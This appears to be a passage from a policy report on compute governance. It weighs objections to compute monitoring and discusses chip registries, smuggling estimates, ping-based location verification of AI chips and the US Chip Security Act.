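The potential benefit is greatest between rival states. Sastry and colleagues cite the Cold War "missile gap", when mistaken estimates of Soviet missile forces created pressure for an American build-up. Large clusters with an unknown purpose could cause similar alarm, which reliable monitoring could reduce. They concede that in some cases more information would make a race worse, and a state that learned it was behind might well speed up.

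### Liberty, growth, power and spies

Sastry and colleagues cite two critics of compute monitoring from 2023, the policy analyst Adam Thierer and the AI researcher Jeremy Howard. One concern is liberty. People now use computers for almost everything, including their health, politics and friendships, so a government that monitors computation could learn a great deal about their private lives. Businesses also have secrets to protect, and some already worry that their cloud provider might steal their work.

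Another concern is that identity checks and licences could slow economic growth by adding delay and expense. Digital technology has done so much for the economy in large part because anyone can start a software business without asking permission. By one official estimate, digital industries make up about a tenth of American GDP. Even if the compute threshold for these rules is high at first, they could eventually cover much of the AI industry as companies use more compute.

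Critics worry most that officials who decide who may use large amounts of compute would have power over something that every ambitious company, university and political movement may come to need. Established companies could persuade the regulator to burden their smaller competitors. Sastry and colleagues add that centralised power has often entrenched inequality, suppressed dissent and led to bad economic decisions.

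They also describe control over computation as "fairly widely distributed" today, which is hard to reconcile with their own evidence that a handful of companies dominate chips and cloud services. Private companies already hold much of the power the critics fear. But a government, unlike a cloud company, can fine or imprison people, so the critics are right to treat official control as a separate danger.

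Sastry and colleagues themselves raise espionage as a practical objection. A regulator that collected reports from every frontier developer would have an exceptional view of the state of the art, so its files would be a "uniquely attractive target" for companies and foreign governments. Some of the details might be so sensitive that only a few people inside the developer know them. Even a rival that learned only how much compute went into a model could estimate how much it must spend to catch up. Officials who left to join a competitor could take such knowledge with them, and a leak could speed up the race that the rules were meant to slow.

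### Do the guardrails answer the critics?

In the 2024 report, Sastry and colleagues answer the privacy objection mainly by leaving small users alone. They would exclude consumer hardware and monitor only large concentrations of AI chips. They estimate that in 2022 such chips made up less than 1 per cent of all high-end chips, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips produced. If governments monitor only these large concentrations, they will learn almost nothing about individuals.

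Small users should also fall below any threshold for checks set at 10^26 operations, because renting that much compute would cost about $520 million. That estimate assumes 93.5 million hours on H100s, running at 30 per cent of their peak, at $5.60 an hour. Sastry and colleagues took the $5.60 from the price for customers who commit for three years, although their text refers to on-demand prices, which are normally higher.

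Cheaper rentals would not quickly overturn the argument. Each dollar in the hourly price of an H100 adds about $94 million to the cost of 10^26 operations. At $2 an hour, the total would still be $187 million, and it would fall to $100 million only at $1.07 an hour. If computing performance per dollar doubled every two years from early 2024, the total would reach that level around the end of 2028.

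Sastry and colleagues were less accurate about who would spend such sums. They expected no start-up to operate at that level, but xAI, founded in 2023, did so with Grok 3. Lower thresholds can include smaller companies. At $5.60 an hour each, the 760 H100s in the 2026 rule's threshold would cost about $37 million a year, which many medium-sized companies could afford.

Another safeguard is to disclose as little as possible. Sastry and colleagues recommend narrow requests, secure channels and strict limits on who sees the answers. They hope a regulator might eventually receive a single bit of information, showing only whether a computation complied with the rules. Nuclear inspectors have similar "information barriers" that confirm facts about a warhead without revealing its design. Until something comparable exists for AI, leaving most customer records with the providers, as Egan and Heim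 propose, would keep the government's files small. It would not protect the reports that frontier developers submit, so the espionage objection remains strong wherever a regulator asks for technical details.

Sastry and colleagues list legal safeguards against abuse of power: limits on what a regulator may request, public consultation, appeals to the courts, protection for whistle-blowers, internal inspectors and public reports. American practice has been mixed. BIS allowed three months for comments on its 2024 proposal before adopting anything, but the proposed identity checks had no minimum size. The 2026 rule sets a minimum, but BIS put it into force on the day of publication and is taking comments afterwards, until 19 January 2027. In a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS stated that the Treasury and the National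 Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Morrison Foerster consider some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier data-centre arrangements "contestable". Companies that served Chinese customers under the old advice may have to dispute those claims with BIS during their 90 days.

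## Chip registries and tracking: can governments know where the chips are?

Reports from developers and checks on cloud customers work only for chips that a government already knows about. To find the rest, it has to learn both who owns them and where they are. A company registered in Singapore can own chips that are in China, and people elsewhere can use chips over the internet even when the chips are where they are supposed to be.

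### Estimates from public information

The least intrusive method is to study what companies and governments already publish. Sastry and colleagues note that outsiders can usually tell which AI companies have a lot of compute, but consider such estimates too coarse to rely on alone. Most large data centres hold ordinary servers, for example, so a satellite image of a big building does not prove that it holds AI chips.

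In Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz, James Sanders, Robi Rahman and Lennart Heim compiled public data on 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. The United States had about 75 per cent of the computing performance in their data and China about 15 per cent, but they estimated that the data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total. The United States probably does rank ahead of China, though the shares are less certain because Chinese owners have good reasons to publish little.

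Epoch AI also tracks the largest data centres through satellite images, permits and company statements. Cooling equipment helps analysts estimate a data centre's power use, because the site has to remove about as much heat as it draws in power. They can then use the power figure to make a rough count of chips. By Epoch AI's estimate, xAI's Colossus had 200,000 chips in March 2025 and needed 300 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip including cooling. An analyst who finds a permit for 150 megawatts could guess that the site will hold about 100,000 similar chips. The guess will be poor if the owner has bought a different generation of chip or leaves half the building empty.

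Analysts can also estimate the number of chips sold by dividing a chip maker's revenue by its average price, then use buyers' accounts to help work out who has them. Epoch AI published such estimates in 2026. The main weakness of this method is that large buyers negotiate secret discounts, so the average price is uncertain. Revenue of $9 billion could mean 300,000 chips at $30,000 each or 250,000 at $36,000.

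Public records can sometimes reveal chips that are somewhere they should not be. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the research group C4ADS, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers to trace how restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China. It identified purchases by universities and examined who owned a company that had imported $4.6 billion worth of chips. This is good evidence that chips are diverted, but the method can only find cases that leave records, so it cannot show how many chips are diverted in total.

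### How a chip registry would work

A registry would replace these estimates with a record of each chip. Sastry and colleagues suggest an international one, which would work roughly as follows:

1. The factory gives every AI chip a unique identifier and enters it in a ledger.
2. Each time the chip changes hands, the seller reports the transfer. This applies to chip makers, server builders, distributors and resellers alike.
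3. The ledger then shows who should have the chip.
4. Auditors compare the ledger with the chips that owners can actually produce.
5. If a chip is missing, the last registered holder has to explain what happened to it and may be liable.

Giving each chip a lasting identifier is difficult because a smuggler could remove a printed serial number. Sastry and colleagues call it an open question how to mark chips cheaply without damaging them. One idea is a "physically unclonable function", which uses the tiny differences that manufacturing leaves between chips of the same design. A tester sends the chip a signal, and the response depends on those differences, so it is hard to make a second chip that responds in the same way.

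A dishonest factory might also leave some chips out of the registry. Sastry and colleagues call these "ghost chips", after unregistered "ghost guns". They think established factories are unlikely to hide chips, and suggest that inspectors could put instruments on the production line or look for undeclared purchases of materials. A secret factory would be very hard to build because so few companies can make advanced chips. Factories that operate openly outside the registry are a bigger problem. China makes its own AI chips, and an international registry would not include them unless China joined.

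A chip registry would be a manageable size, since AI chips are a small share of all chips and many countries already keep registers of tens of millions of cars. Sastry and colleagues worry more about misuse. They want governments to work out what a corrupt or oppressive official could do with a registry before committing to one.

No international chip registry seems to exist as of December 2026, but several groups have proposed parts of one. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, suggested that BIS use its existing powers to require notice of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership, which would create an American registry of controlled chips abroad. The new export rule of November 2026 provides a little of the same information. According to McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, the rule requires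 licences for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, so BIS will at least see the declared buyer.

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that US senators suspect of sending Nvidia chips to China, suggests that a registry could track resales but not show who really controls the buyer. McGuire writes that Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but that Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. A registry of resales would have shown those transfers as they happened. But it would have recorded Megaspeed as a Singaporean company, the same status on paper that let suppliers ship to it without a licence.

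### The comparison with uranium

The registry resembles the way nuclear inspectors account for uranium, and Sastry and colleagues devote an appendix to the comparison. Both enriched uranium and advanced chips are physical goods that few can produce and that large projects need in quantity. Sastry and colleagues also quote Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, who argued in 2023 that arms control worked for nuclear weapons because they were "physical objects and thus countable", whereas AI is essentially conceptual. A registry is one answer to this objection, because the chips that AI runs on can be counted.

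But an accurate count of chips is less informative than an accurate count of uranium. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb is roughly fixed, while better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given ability. Uranium has to stay in the bomb, whereas a developer can copy a finished model to other machines, and the model then no longer depends on the chips that trained it. Inspectors can also learn something about uranium's purpose by measuring its enrichment, because reactor fuel is usually much less enriched than weapons material. The same AI chip can train a harmless translation system or a dangerous model, so a government with an accurate count would still need to know what the chips are doing.

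### How many chips go missing?

Smuggling is the main reason governments now want to track chips. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, but McGuire found Huang's answers evasive.

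CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) quotes a later estimate of more than 450,000 over 2024 and 2025. If those chips were about as fast as an H100 on average, they would be enough for four clusters of the size that the 2023 order required owners to report.

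Both figures are very uncertain. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner that indictments and journalists have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, which set a minimum. Researchers at CNAS and Epoch AI then used statistical models to estimate how much went undetected. The true total is twice the known amount if half of all smuggling is hidden and ten times the known amount if 90 per cent is hidden, and nobody knows which is closer. Researchers cannot work out the total from sales figures either, because a 10 per cent error in a count of five million chips would exceed the whole two-year estimate.

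The known cases are much smaller than the estimated total. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, a case about the export or attempted export of at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. At about $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, less than 4 per cent of CNAS's median estimate for 2024. A Texas company and its owner had already pleaded guilty. Investigations had widened by November 2026, when federal investigators were looking into whether companies had unlawfully rerouted chips and the Commerce Department had placed restrictions on seven Asian firms (Nash 2026, *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*).

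BIS finds such cases through trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips, companies' own disclosures and visits to buyers. US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments they considered risky, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A hidden tracker follows one shipment for a while, so BIS can't use it to find other chips a year after their sale.

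### Checking a chip's location by signal

A chip in a data centre can help to prove where it is by answering a message. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret cryptographic key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. No signal can travel faster than light, and in optical fibre light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, the figure used in the forum post *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*. Since the message has to go there and back,

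maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. It can't be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds.

A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow reply can also come from a nearby chip, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delay. An honest owner with a slow connection could therefore fail the test. The forum post discusses a time limit of 6 milliseconds, which rules out anything beyond 600 kilometres. On a network six times slower than the ideal, a chip would have to be within 100 kilometres of the server to reply in time. Good coverage therefore needs servers near the places where people use chips. Near a border, even a fast reply may not show which country the chip is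 in.

Satellite positioning such as GPS would be more precise than signal delay, but IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) judges that it would be easier to falsify. The authors consider signal delay precise enough to enforce export controls and recommend combining it with a central chip registry. This makes sense because a location is suspicious only if somebody knows where the chip is supposed to be. Even a chip in China may be there legally, because the US government decided to allow some sales of Nvidia's H200, as Tang and Tran discuss in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

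The method also depends on the key staying inside the chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026), warn that an adversary who has the chip might extract the key. They propose identifying chips by their hardware fingerprints, an idea similar to the unclonable functions in the 2024 report. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, though only in small tests.

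### What the CSET study found

The most thorough public assessment is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026. They compared physical inspections, inspections by post or video, inventory software, and several ways of locating a chip electronically, judging whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspection and signal timing, which they call ping-based location verification, met all four criteria.

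They simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated how many diverted chips each method would find per dollar. Physical inspections did not beat signal timing in any scenario, but inspectors would still be useful for following up suspicious results. CSET describes the overall cost as "feasible but non-trivial".

Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen expect the system to give BIS leads to investigate and to make smuggling more expensive, because smugglers would have to get around it. They say nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. They also think the system's shortcomings are significant and have received too little attention. For example, a chip that stops responding gives investigators a lead, but it may only have lost its connection.

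They recommend that one organisation know where every chip should be, even after several resales, and report any that are elsewhere. This organisation could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party, and its records would amount to a partial registry. A separate body certified by BIS should run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. At first, companies could choose any method that met the four criteria, and BIS could later require the ones that worked best.

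The sharpest criticism concerns security. The R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) objects to signing location messages in an area of the chip designed to keep data safe from outsiders, because a new network path into that area might let attackers in. The landmark servers would be another target, and CSET estimates the system would need between 39 and 500 of them. The advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, which supports location checks, replies that modern AI chips can already prove their identity and configuration remotely, and that the software could not see what a chip is computing.

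These two positions partly concern different designs. CAIS Action Fund defends a software version that uses existing features. According to R Street, CSET found that signing in software was the cheapest option but the least secure, while signing in new hardware was the most secure but would exclude all chips already in use. CSET chose a compromise, which was to change the firmware (the low-level code that controls the chip). That would make the checks harder to defeat than the software version, but would require changing the part of the chip that R Street most wants to leave alone. An independent security test of the firmware before any mandate would address R Street's objection better than assurances from either side.

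### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, which would require tracking of advanced chips sold abroad. Its supporters include Democrats such as Representative Bill Foster, and by February 2026 it had nine sponsors in the Senate and 33 in the House, according to ASF and GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026). GeoComply sells location-checking technology, so it has an interest in the bill.

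*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after the bill became law to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. The mechanism could use signal timing or periodic audits at the buyer's site, for example. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, which would give a dishonest owner time to prepare. The duty applies when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so it seems to leave out chips that are already overseas and stay with the same owner.

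In the same month, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November, Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

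Nvidia's products are better evidence of whether chips can be located than a private conversation. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use the software. Collecting locations from cooperative customers is therefore feasible. It is still unproven whether the checks would work against a deceptive customer, so the industry's description of them as "untested" is fair in that respect.

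By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. House and Senate leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence authorisation act, along with two bills restricting sales of chips and chip-making machines to China. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last legislator whose approval they needed, agreed on 3 December, Faisal reports. McGuire expected Congress to pass all three bills by the end of the year, but it had not done so by 5 December. Beijing had denounced the three measures in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

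Even a perfect location check would not show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025) gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. BIS would have to rely on the cloud company's knowledge of its customers to distinguish between these uses, as the November 2026 rule on remote access already does. Foster wants to go further, with a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip and a check of that licence before the chip could connect.
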